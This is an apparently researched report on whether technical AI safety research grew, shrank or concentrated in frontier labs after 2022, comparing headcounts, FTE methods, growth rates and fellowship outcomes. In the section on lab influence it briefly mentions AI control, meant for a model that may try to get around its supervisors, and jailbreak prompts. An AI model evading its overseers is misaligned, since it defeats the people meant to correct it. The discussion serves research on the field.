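# Technical AI safety work after 2022: whether it grew, shrank or moved into frontier labs

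## What can be counted and what each answer would mean

Technical AI safety research is machine-learning, mathematical or conceptual work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Some researchers study what happens inside a neural network (interpretability), some test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), and others look for ways to supervise systems that people cannot fully trust. Non-technical work addresses the same risks through policy, governance, advocacy and strategy.

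McAleese produced the two best-known counts of the field. The first, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), defined AI safety as work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded the safety of self-driving cars and bias in algorithms. It counted governance, policy and "meta-level" work, such as counting researchers, as non-technical. Sources draw the line between technical and non-technical work differently. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a catalogue of research directions, leaves out governance, including "technical policy", which it uses to mean forecasting, the monitoring of computing power, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). McAleese's follow-up, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), divides some organisations between the two categories, listing the UK's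 AI Security Institute with 50 technical staff and 25 in governance.

Where technical researchers work became a live question after 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the companies that build such models attracted a lot of money and grew quickly. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Policy work expanded in the same years. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and people in the field interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named the past neglect of policy among the movement's mistakes and governance research among the directions that most excited them. McAleese's totals rise from about 300 technical researchers in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, but they don't show who employs those researchers, so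 they can't settle whether independent technical research shrank as some safety researchers joined the labs and others took up policy. In a March 2026 opinion piece, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson guessed that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### Full-time equivalents and employers

Most counts of researchers use the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full-time work for a year. UNCTAD's *Employed in R&D in FTE* defines it for official statistics as the hours a person or group spends on research and development, divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. A professor who gives 30% of the working week to safety and a doctoral student who gives all of it count as two people but 1.3 FTEs. Eurostat (2026) publishes counts of research staff both in FTEs and by headcount.

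People counting AI safety researchers have adopted the full-time equivalent (FTE) but not the surveys used to calculate it. McAleese checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and the organisation's output, then made what the comments under the 2025 count call "an intuitive guess". Such guesses can be far off. The 2025 count lists 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute. A staff member there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks in question, which would make about six FTEs. McAleese offered to lower the entry. FTE figures in this literature are therefore rough, and a gap of five between two organisations may not reflect a real difference.

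Official statistics sort research employers into business, government, higher education and private nonprofits. For AI safety the business category is too coarse, because it would put Anthropic in one box with a company of three people. A more useful division has six types:

- Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some counts add Meta or xAI.
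- Universities house research groups of professors, postdocs and students, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.
- Nonprofits live largely on grants and donations. METR, which evaluates models for dangerous abilities, is one, and Redwood Research is another.
- Government institutes test models and do research on public money. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest in McAleese's technical table.
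- Startups sell safety or security tools, or hope to, without training frontier models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had 29 technical FTEs in the 2025 count.
- Independent researchers have no employer in the field and work on grants or savings.

Many people fit two of these types or none. A doctoral student may spend half the year as an intern at a lab, and a fellow in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, may have a mentor at Google DeepMind. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for research statistics, separates a unit's own employees from outside contributors and discusses when doctoral and master's students count as research staff. AI safety has no such common rule. The largest entry in McAleese's 2022 table is a row called "Other", which holds 80 of the 277 technical researchers. It mixes independents, programme participants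 and graduate students whom McAleese found on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. McAleese's range for that row was 15 to 150.

These choices affect the lab share, the fraction of all technical AI safety FTEs that work at frontier labs. For example, a field of 250 people might include 50 lab employees and 20 fellows with mentors at labs. The lab share is 20% if the fellows are counted under their host programme and 28% if they are counted under their mentors' labs.

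### Shrinking, moving and concentrating

People who say that safety research has dried up, or that it has "gone into the labs", may mean any of three things. The field *shrank* if the total number of technical FTEs fell. It *moved* if people or projects left other employers for frontier labs. It *concentrated* if the labs' share of those FTEs rose. If L is the number of FTEs at labs and R is the number everywhere else, the lab share is L / (L + R). That share rises exactly when L grows by a larger percentage than R, so the field can concentrate without anyone changing jobs.

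Four possible changes to a hypothetical field show how much the three can differ. The field starts with 50 researchers at labs and 200 elsewhere.

| | Labs | Others | Total | Lab share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 200 | 250 | 20% |
| Labs triple, others grow by half | 150 | 300 | 450 | 33% |
| 50 people go from other employers to labs | 100 | 150 | 250 | 40% |
| 100 people outside the labs quit the field | 50 | 100 | 150 | 33% |
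| 30 people go to labs, others hire 250 | 80 | 420 | 500 | 16% |

If the number of people working on safety grows from 50 to 150 at the labs and from 200 to 300 elsewhere, the total rises by 80%, the number at labs by 200% and the lab share by 13 percentage points. One observer could truthfully report a boom and another a shift towards the labs. Both groups add 100 people, so the lab share rises only because the labs started from a smaller base.

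The figures cannot show whether researchers moved into the labs. The labs may have hired all 100 new people from university courses or other industries, or they may have hired all 100 from nonprofits and academic groups, which then hired 200 replacements and newcomers. Both histories would produce the same row in the table. Telling them apart requires tracking the careers of individual researchers, or at least the history of particular projects.

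The lab share also reaches 33% when 100 people outside the labs quit and the labs hire nobody, so the field can become more concentrated in the labs without anyone moving there. The share alone doesn't show whether the field is growing or collapsing. Moves to the labs also don't guarantee a higher lab share. In the last row, people leave for the labs, but the lab share falls because other employers hire faster than they lose staff.

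Two other claims are often made alongside these. The first is that independent effort turned to policy. That is a change in the kind of work, regardless of who funds it, and it lowers the technical total unless others take up the technical work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, is an example. McAleese's 2025 tables show its technical work, with 10 FTEs, ending in 2024 and its advocacy work, with 5, starting the same year. The second claim is that safety fell behind the rest of AI. Olson makes this kind of complaint, comparing safety staffing with the money spent on making systems more powerful. If a lab's safety staff triples while its whole workforce grows tenfold, safety has grown in headcount but fallen as a share of the workforce, and it would be wrong to call that shrinking without specifying which measure is meant.

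### Headcounts and paper counts

Nearly all the published evidence consists of headcounts and paper counts. A headcount, which here includes counts in FTEs, is made by listing organisations, estimating the number of researchers at each and adding them up. It measures labour, which the three claims are mostly about, but only at the listed organisations. In the comments under the EA Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an academic in technical safety objected that McAleese had actually counted the people at AI safety organisations, and that plenty of safety work happens in places that do not use the label. McAleese agreed and gave the example of a researcher on large language models who splits the week between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods, and none of whose time is included in the count.

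The count may also leave out people inside the labs. McAleese counted teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that many other employees might do some safety work. Both omissions lower the total, but missing academics make the labs' share look too high, while missing lab staff make it look too low. The headcount alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

Counting papers measures research output. It requires choosing a set of conferences or journals, deciding which papers concern safety, and assigning each paper to the organisations behind it. The count includes work by academics who never call it safety research, and a sceptic can check it paper by paper. It leaves out research that nobody publishes or that appears only as a blog post, and companies have more reasons than universities to withhold results.

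The labs' share of papers depends heavily on the rule for assigning papers to organisations. Counting by *primary affiliation* credits each paper only to the organisation that led it, while counting by *any affiliation* credits every organisation with at least one author. If labs lead two papers out of ten and supply a junior co-author on five more, their share is 20% by the first rule and 70% by the second. A lab whose staff often mentor and co-author on papers led elsewhere will therefore look much larger under the second rule. The first rule is better for measuring who directs the work, and the second for measuring who takes part in it.

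A rise in papers is fair evidence of a rise in researchers if the distribution of papers per researcher stays the same. In a 2022 post, McAleese fits Alignment Forum posts to Lotka's law, which says that the number of authors with X publications is about C / Xⁿ, where C is the number of authors with just one. With C = 80 and n = 2.3, about 16 authors have two posts and about 6 have three. Doubling C while n stays the same doubles every group, so total output doubles too.

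Inferring the number of researchers from the number of papers is reasonable within one kind of employer over a few years, but not across kinds of employer that publish at different rates. If 100 lab researchers each publish one paper every two years and 100 university researchers each publish two a year, the labs have half the researchers but only 50 of the 250 annual papers, or 20%. A low lab share of papers may therefore mean that labs have few researchers or that their researchers publish less often.

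Both methods also require someone to decide what counts as safety, which is hardest at the labs. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning there. One of its examples is WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Several researchers with safety motives joined the project, partly on the argument that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and the project's code and methods were then used in ChatGPT. The essay is a polemic, and its view of people's motives is open to dispute, but whatever those motives were, the WebGPT team could defensibly be counted as either safety staff or product staff. Present-day safety work, such as content filters and abuse monitoring, is also hard to classify, and only some counts include it.

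Neither method measures computing power. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that universities have plenty of students who want to do safety research, but that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. A doctoral student and a lab researcher each count as one FTE, but the lab researcher may be able to run experiments that the student could never afford. For experiments on the largest models, a headcount therefore understates the labs' share of what the field can do. The gap matters less for theory, which needs little hardware.

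The counts also miss research done by AI agents. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's registration filing, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve AI systems. Those commitments cover the whole company, and the share that will go to safety research is unknown. But if agents take over part of that research, a lab could double its safety work without hiring anyone. Its headcount would not change, and any resulting papers would be counted under the humans who signed them. This error is probably small for 2022 to 2025, but it is larger for counts that run into 2026.

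## The case that technical safety work grew

McAleese put technical AI safety research at 277 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2022 and 604 in September 2025, so by these headcounts the field roughly doubled in three years. Most figures from before the first count were guesses, so the evidence for growth up to 2022 is weaker than the evidence for growth since then.

### Guesses before late 2022

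McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* lists the estimates that people in the field were using at the time. A Vox article, which it dates to 2020, said about 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety. A presentation gave fewer than 100 for 2021. In 2022, one forum post gave 100 to 200 and another about 150, while Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimated that there were about ten groups with about ten researchers each. These figures suggest that the field doubled or tripled in two years.

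The 2020 date for the estimate of 50 researchers is probably wrong. The EA Handbook (2020), in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, links to the Vox article at an address containing the date 21 December 2018. Growth from 50 researchers to 150 would be 73% a year between 2020 and 2022, but 32% a year over the four years from 2018.

The 2022 guess was also partly based on the earlier ones, so the series can't be treated as separate measurements of a growing field. The 2022 range of 100 to 200 comes from *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022), a post addressed to effective altruists (EAs). A footnote bases the range on earlier figures of "fewer than 100" as of 2017 and "around 50" as of 2018, 430 respondents to a survey of effective altruists who worked on AI in some way, including governance, and a Cambridge course on AI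 safety with close to 100 facilitators, most of whom did no technical research.

People also disagreed about the size of the field. In the replies to tlevin's post, one reader called the range a serious undercount, having counted 300 people two years earlier. Others objected that this older count included 40 people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research staff page listed nine. When pressed for a figure in full-time equivalents, the reader gave 350 and asked that nobody treat it as authoritative.

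Todd put the number of researchers at about 30 for 2017 and about 100 for 2022, which is growth of 27% a year. That rate is still a guess, but his numbers are the most useful for measuring growth because both come from one person, rather than from people who may define the field differently.

### McAleese's count of September 2022

McAleese replaced the single guess with a separate one for each organisation, and counted research scientists, research engineers and analysts alike as researchers. McAleese considered a web page listing an organisation's researchers the most reliable evidence, followed by answers from people who worked there, publications, and LinkedIn's staff figures. To estimate DeepMind's number from publications, McAleese scraped the papers tagged as safety research and counted their distinct authors. For OpenAI, McAleese first decided by hand which publications concerned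 safety.

Each row was then given a point estimate, lower and upper bounds meant as a 95% confidence interval, and a grade for the quality of the information. Redwood Research was estimated at 12 people, with a range of 10 to 20 and a grade of "High", while Anthropic was estimated at 15, with a range of 5 to 40 and a grade of "Low".

Some rows needed a lot of judgement. The website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI listed 40 people: 2 researchers, 6 research fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. McAleese doubted that all of them worked there full time and entered 25. A commenter who went through the same names thought perhaps six did recognisable alignment research. Both figures are within the row's published range of 5 to 50.

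Finally, McAleese added people who worked at none of the listed organisations. The first estimate was the number of authors on the Alignment Forum, but a commenter pointed out that four or five of the year's top authors there were already in the table under their employers. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there over about six months and put the 80 or so who appeared nowhere else in the table into a large row called "Other".

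Sorted by type of employer, the 22 rows give these subtotals:

| Employer | Rows in the 2022 table | FTEs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | 55 | 15–150 |
| Universities | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Future of Humanity Institute, six smaller groups | 68 | 26–133 |
| Nonprofits | Redwood Research, MIRI, Center for AI Safety, FAR, Apart Research, Alignment Research Center | 48 | 30–80 |
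| Startups | Conjecture, GoodAI, Aligned AI, Encultured AI | 26 | 13–45 |
| Government | none | 0 | – |
| Independents, students and programme participants | "Other" | 80 | 15–150 |
| Total | | 277 | 99–558 |

McAleese obtained the total range by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. The field would have been as small as 99 or as large as 558 only if every row's estimate was wrong in the same direction, which could happen if McAleese's idea of who counts was too generous or too strict throughout. If the errors were independent, many would cancel. Taking the square root of the sum of each row's squared distance from its bound, the usual method for independent errors, gives a range of roughly 200 to 375. Most of the remaining width comes from the "Other" row.

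Another survey from 2022, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, offers a partial check because it gives team sizes for many of the same organisations. For small organisations, its estimates are close to McAleese's, though both draw on the same public information. It lists 2 to 5 researchers at Aligned AI where McAleese has 4, 3 at the Alignment Research Center where McAleese has 2, and 7 to 10 FTEs at the Center for AI Safety where McAleese has 10. The estimates for Anthropic differ much more, with about 35 technical staff in the survey, marked with a question mark, and 15 in McAleese's count.

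The rounded total of 300 soon came into general use. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay arguing that far too few people worked on the problem, called it plausible "if we're counting generously" and compared it with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers. The essay treated 300 as, if anything, a little high, though a lower number would have suited its argument better.

### Hilton's three estimates

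Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, revised the figure that 80,000 Hours had been quoting. Hilton estimated a slightly different quantity, the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) spent directly on reducing existential risk from AI, but estimated technical work separately, using three methods.

Hilton based one estimate on AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. For each organisation, Hilton looked at the number of staff and researchers listed and judged how many worked directly on the risk. The mean estimate was 196 technical FTEs, with a 90% interval of 76 to 536. It could be too low because the database may lack some organisations, or too high because it may count some people twice and still include people who have left.

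Hilton adapted another estimate from a model by Gavin Leech, who had counted organisations and then added a share of academic research. Hilton changed the share of computer science that counted as relevant, to fit the narrower definition, and made a similar allowance for academics in other subjects. This gave a mean of 580 and an interval of 125 to 1,848. For the remaining estimate, Hilton reclassified a few organisations in McAleese's table, which gave a mean of 267 and an interval of 110 to 552.

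Hilton combined the three with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and, for three of them, takes the cube root:

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) = 30,352,560^(1/3) ≈ 312

A geometric mean suits estimates that may be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, because an estimate that is double the true value cancels one that is half of it. An ordinary average would give 348, because the largest estimate raises it. The same procedure gives about 107 FTEs for governance and strategy. The technical and governance figures add up to about 420, which Hilton published as "around 400", with three quarters of them technical.

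The highest figure, which comes from the method that counts part of academia, has a large effect on the result. The geometric mean of the other two is 229. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues for including academics. The weakest form of its argument is that at least some research on current systems will probably help align much more capable ones, whether or not the researchers intend it to. The essay also shows how small the field looks without academics. Of 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, its author knew of 37 who worked on the subject full time. Counting university groups that study, say, why image classifiers fail on unusual inputs gives a total near Hilton's 580, while counting only groups worried about advanced AI gives one near 200.

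McAleese's table is one of the three inputs to the estimate of 312, so that estimate does not independently confirm McAleese's 277. Dropping the table leaves 196 and 580, whose geometric mean is 337. The two other methods therefore support a figure of around 300, but only as the midpoint between estimates that differ by a factor of three.

Hilton's revision also shows how an estimate can rise while the field stays the same size. Until December 2022, 80,000 Hours put the total at 300 people, about 200 of them in technical work. The new technical figure was 50% higher, but Hilton said this reflected a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. Comparing the old figure with a later one from another source would therefore count this correction as growth.

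### The count of September 2025

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese counted the field again with the same unit and a similar method, which is a reason to give it the most weight. McAleese found organisations using Google searches, Gemini Deep Research (an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports) and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, the mentoring programme. The dataset holds 70 organisations with 629 technical FTEs. Three of them had closed or ended their technical work in 2024: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a group at New York University. That leaves 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations, though the table has only 66 active rows because McAleese deleted a duplicate.

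The same sorting by employer gives:

| Employer | Largest entries in 2025 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 | 55 | 90 |
| Universities | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15, David Bau's group 12 | 68 | 136 |
| Nonprofits | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20, Apollo Research 19 | 48 | 253 |
| Startups | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 | 26 | 73 |
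| Government | AI Security Institute 50 | 0 | 51 |
| Independents and others | one researcher listed by name | 80 | 1 |
| Total | | 277 | 604 |

A few of the classifications are debatable. The nonprofit row includes MATS, the Berkeley research centre Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which together have 48 FTEs and host many people temporarily. In 2022 McAleese would have put most such people under "Other". Moving all 48 to the last row would still leave the nonprofits with 205 FTEs, more than four times their number in 2022.

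FTEs grew at every kind of employer except the one in the last row. The labs added 35, though McAleese conceded that the lab entries might be too low. University FTEs doubled. Most of the increase came from nonprofits, startups and the British government. By these figures, technical work outside the labs grew from 222 FTEs to 514 after 2022.

In 2022 "Other" made up 29% of the total, but the 2025 table has no such row. The 2025 count therefore omits independent researchers and students who post on the Alignment Forum without belonging to any listed group, although there is no reason to think that they stopped working. A fairer comparison would leave them out of both years. Removing "Other" from the 2022 total leaves 197, and removing the three host organisations and the one named individual from the 2025 total leaves 555. On that basis the field grew by a factor of 2.8 in three years, compared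 with 2.2 using the published totals.

Wider coverage, by contrast, makes the growth look larger than it was, because McAleese searched harder in 2025 and listed groups that had existed, uncounted, in 2022. But if the field had not grown at all, 327 of the 604 FTEs counted in 2025 would have to be people who were already doing technical safety work in 2022 and whom McAleese missed. Some certainly were, but that is harder to believe of everyone in McAleese's evaluations category. It has 100 FTEs, all at the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which date from 2023. Some of their staff may have come from older employers in the field, nearly half of which closed, shrank or dropped out of the table between the two counts. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, for instance, went from 25 FTEs to 10, and OpenAI from 20 to 15. But the losses across all these older employers total only about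 65 FTEs. Even if all 65 had gone to the three evaluators, about a third of the staff there would be newcomers, former independents or people whose old employers had replaced them.

### How fast the field grew

From 277 to 604 is a factor of 2.18. Over three years that means

(604 / 277)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.30,

or 30% a year, at which pace a field doubles in a little over two and a half years. The uncertainty in the starting figure carries over to the rate. If the true number in 2022 was 375, the top of the range for independent errors, growth was 17% a year, and if it was 200, growth was 45%. Even from the extreme upper bound of 558 the field would have grown, by just under 3% a year. These rates take the 2025 total as exact, which it is not, and McAleese published no range for it.

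*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* itself reports a lower rate, 21%, which McAleese got by fitting an exponential curve to the years from 2010 to 2025. There were no yearly staff figures to fit, so the model assumes that each organisation has had its present number of researchers since it was founded. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded, though it is very unlikely to have had a safety team by then. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute add 10 each, which brings the model's total for 2010 to 50.

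Overestimating the starting total makes growth look slower than it was. Growth from 50 in 2010 to 604 in 2025 is 18% a year, but if DeepMind is counted as having one safety researcher in 2010 instead of 30, the starting total is 21 and the rate is 25%. A commenter who had been around the field in 2015 said the model's figure for that year, about 50 FTEs, was also too high, and remembered at most 30. McAleese agreed and suggested that a better model might start each organisation with one FTE and let it grow steadily, though that would fail for organisations that expand fast and then level off. The 21% rate is best read as a low estimate of the long-run trend. Only the 30% rate measures change after 2022, at least as far as the two totals are comparable.

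McAleese's 2022 model was based on this kind of gradual growth, with each organisation rising in a straight line from zero at its founding to its size in 2022. The fitted curve rose by 28% a year and, extended to 2025, gives 484 technical FTEs. The actual count was 604, a quarter more.

That sounds like an acceleration, but it mostly reflects where the curve stood in 2022. A curve that grows by 28% a year and reaches 484 in 2025 must have passed through about 231 in 2022, well below the 277 that McAleese had just counted. Starting from the count itself, three years at 28% lead to

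277 × 1.28³ ≈ 581,

and 604 is only 4% above that. The field kept growing at about the rate the model had found for the years before, which is close to the 27% in Todd's guesses as well. The number of organisations did run far ahead of expectation. McAleese's model had 20 of them in 2022 and expected 40 by 2029, and the 2025 dataset already has 67. Part of that gap must be due to the more thorough search.

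The curve in McAleese's graphs flattens in 2025, and a reader asked whether growth had begun to level off. McAleese thought not, because the count dates from September and leaves out organisations founded later in the year or too new to have been noticed. Another reader compared the 21% figure with growth of perhaps 30 to 40% a year among researchers who make AI more capable. At 21% the safety field would be growing more slowly than that group, while at 30% it would roughly keep pace with the lower end of the range.

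### Figures for 2026

The later totals are higher but less precise. 80,000 Hours' current problem profile, *Loss of control*, cites the organisation's 2022 estimate of about 300 people working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100 for technical and non-technical work together. It suggests that 1,100 may be an undercount, because McAleese included only organisations that call their work AI safety, and puts the present number working on major AI risks at "a few thousand". 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* also estimates that a few thousand people are focused on the most important challenges from AI.

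Neither page gives the number of these people who do technical research or the method 80,000 Hours used to reach the figure. The definition is also wider than McAleese's because it includes people who work on major risks other than a loss of control over AI systems. If "a few thousand" means at least 2,000 and a little over half are technical, as in McAleese's 2025 totals, there would be about 1,100 technical researchers, nearly twice the 2025 count. But a wider definition probably adds more policy people than engineers, and the jump from McAleese's total of 1,100 people to a few thousand looks much more like a change in who counts than one year's hiring. The figures are good evidence that 80,000 Hours thinks the field is larger than McAleese's total, but they don't reliably show how fast it grew.

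Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports a newer count by Olson of roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about four times McAleese's total for frontier labs, but Olson's count has no clear definition of safety work.

Training also appears to have grown. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. These are temporary programmes like MATS, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. In the summer of 2022, MATS, already among the best known, had about 31 fellows.

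The number of fellows is hard to reconcile with a field of about 600, even though fellowships are not jobs and some fellows may be doing legal or policy research. A field of that size growing at 30% a year would add roughly 180 people in the year after the count. If even a quarter of 2,000 fellows went on to technical safety work, they would add 500. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni now work in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* doubts that the other programmes do as well, and says many fellows may not find a place because organisations lack senior researchers to supervise them and so look for recruits who can already work independently. Either most of the 2026 fellows will leave the field soon after they finish, or the field is already considerably larger than the 2025 count.

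## The case that the work moved into frontier labs

Many people in the field believe that technical safety research moved into the frontier labs. These labs train the most capable systems, control the computing power for studying them, and can pay more than a nonprofit or a university. On this view, researchers take jobs there and the important work moves with them.

This view holds that both influence and people moved into the labs, and either could be true without the other. A lab with ten safety researchers could decide how its model behaves while hundreds of people elsewhere write papers that nobody at the lab reads. Hundreds of people could also leave universities for labs and keep studying problems they could have studied anywhere.

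### Why the labs might matter most

Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, defends the claim about influence. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" on the technical side of AI safety. He was pitching to potential recruits, but he had spent much of the interview giving reasons for this view.

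Those reasons concern how a company builds a model. Shah told the interviewer, Wiblin, that Gemini is a single set of weights (the numbers that training produces) that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once. It must follow instructions, run fast, handle several languages and behave safely, and a change that improves one of these can unexpectedly harm another. A new technique for training Gemini therefore doesn't help users until someone who works at Google has tested it against the model's other requirements. Shah said the team had plenty of ideas and increasingly needed engineers to implement them.

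Outside research meets the same obstacle, because Shah's team can adopt only a few new things at a time. The team favours a finished solution, a dataset or a test, preferably from someone who has already checked how much computing power and delay it adds. It is unlikely to use work that only explains a phenomenon, though Shah thinks people should do such work. Insiders and outsiders also had different priorities on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. A year or two before the interview, outside researchers took successful jailbreaks as a sign that the companies were bad at aligning their models. According to Shah, Google DeepMind hadn't tried to stop jailbreaks, because it didn't think the models of the time were capable enough for serious misuse.

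Yet the outside research that Shah found most useful came from a nonprofit, Redwood Research. It developed AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if the model is trying to get around its supervisors. Redwood's first paper on the subject showed how to compare safeguards for safety and usefulness. Redwood therefore supplied a good part of the framework for what Shah expects to be Google DeepMind's main argument, in the medium term, that Gemini won't cause harm through misaligned goals. This fits Shah's view of who puts safety into practice, but it is weak evidence that most of the valuable research happens at labs.

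Access to models is a better argument for working inside a lab. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that their team has frontier models, information about how the company made them and a lot of computing power, so it can do research that would be hard outside a frontier lab. They add that they often have ideas for projects that would gain little from being done inside a lab, and that they encourage staff to advise people outside on these. Labs also share some of their advantage with outside researchers. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, describe Gemma Scope, an open set of interpretability tools for two of Google's smaller models, which the team released partly to make more ambitious research possible outside the industry.

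Pay may matter less than one would expect. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd accepts that nonprofit training programmes pay less than technology internships and argues that this helps them select people who care about the cause. MATS, which Kidd co-directs, cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $30 in two steps during 2023. Before the second cut, it asked its alumni, and 85% said they would accept the lower rate. Kidd also reports that 87% of MATS alumni were interested in working at a government AI safety institute, where wages are lower than at a lab.

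In *Career Update*, the security researcher Carlini gives a more practical reason for choosing a lab. Carlini joined Anthropic in 2025 after considering a nonprofit and an academic career. The Anthropic job would have been easy to leave after two months if it went badly, while a nonprofit or academic post would have meant committing for two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time.

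### How fast the lab teams grew

Google DeepMind has published growth rates for its team. Shah and colleagues reported that the AGI Safety and Alignment team grew by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% by August 2024. Together that makes

1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90,

so the team nearly doubled in about 20 months, which is roughly 47% a year. McAleese's totals imply growth of 30% a year for the whole field from 2022 to 2025.

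The growth rates don't show where the team's new people came from. Some may have come from elsewhere in Google, since the team had changed its structure since its previous update. The rates also leave out Gemini Safety, a sister team that does safety training for the current models, and they don't fit McAleese's counts very well. Applied to the 20 FTEs that McAleese gave DeepMind in 2022, they produce 38 by August 2024, but McAleese listed only 30 a year later.

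In December 2025, when Shah gave the interview, Google DeepMind was hiring "quite a bit less" than Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the openings Shah recommended was for engineers to work on AI control within the security team. Those engineers would do safety work without adding to the safety team's headcount. By July 2026, Farquhar and Shah were recruiting for all areas of their own team's work.

The available growth rate for Anthropic comes from an outsider, Kidd, who said in January 2026 on *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while MATS and FAR.AI, another nonprofit, were doubling. Three years of tripling would multiply a team by 27. McAleese's estimate for Anthropic rose from 15 FTEs in 2022 to 40 in 2025, a factor of 2.7, so Kidd's rate probably describes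 one recent year or a team that began very small. Shah's remark indicates that OpenAI was hiring quickly but doesn't include a rate, and the company also lost safety researchers in those years.

The labs' share of the field in McAleese's tables fell from 20% to 15% because their FTEs rose by 64% while everyone else's rose by 132%. The lab entries are open to doubt, though, and if the labs had employed more than about 127 people in 2025, their share would have risen.

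### Where fellowship graduates went

The jobs people take after research fellowships are one indication of whether the labs were absorbing the field's new researchers. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, a third of them from MATS. Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. About 4.5%, or some 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Clay gave no figure for fellows on the labs' safety teams, which would be the most relevant one for judging whether safety work moved into the labs.

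The other figures do limit how large the share at lab safety teams could be. If 80% of the 647 fellows work in AI safety, that is about 518 people. If more than half of those work at nonprofits, fewer than 259 are split among lab safety teams, universities, governments, startups and independent work. Lab safety teams would then employ less than 40% of all fellows, and probably much less.

Clay produced these estimates quickly, judged by eye who was working in AI safety, and calls the results directional. The sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. It also includes fellows from governance and journalism programmes, who have little reason to join a lab's research team, so technical fellows probably go to labs more often than the average fellow in the sample.

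MATS is a better guide to technical careers, but its published results mostly describe what work its alumni do, not who employs them. In a 2024 survey of 72 early alumni, MATS found 49% working on alignment or control and 29% doing alignment research independently. Kidd explained that alumni on the labs' safety teams generally chose "working on alignment or control", so the 49% includes people at labs such as Anthropic as well as people at outside groups such as Redwood Research.

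MATS reported on 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension after its early 2024 programme. By December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 6% worked at technical safety organisations, 6% were building skills in other industries and 17% had no job yet. If these groups don't overlap, they make up 84% of the cohort. At most 22% could then have been on lab safety teams, even if the "technical safety organisations" were all labs and the remaining 16% had all joined one. The cohort was small, the figures date from a few months after the programme, and some of the independent researchers may have joined labs later.

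A later survey appears to point the other way, but its figures don't divide alumni neatly by employer. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses, and published results by cohort for 106 of them. Weighting each cohort by its size gives 81% under "frontier lab" and 95% under "AI safety org". At least 81 of the 106 must therefore appear in both columns, and few people hold two such jobs at once. The table may count labs as safety organisations, or the lab column may measure something other than a current job. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

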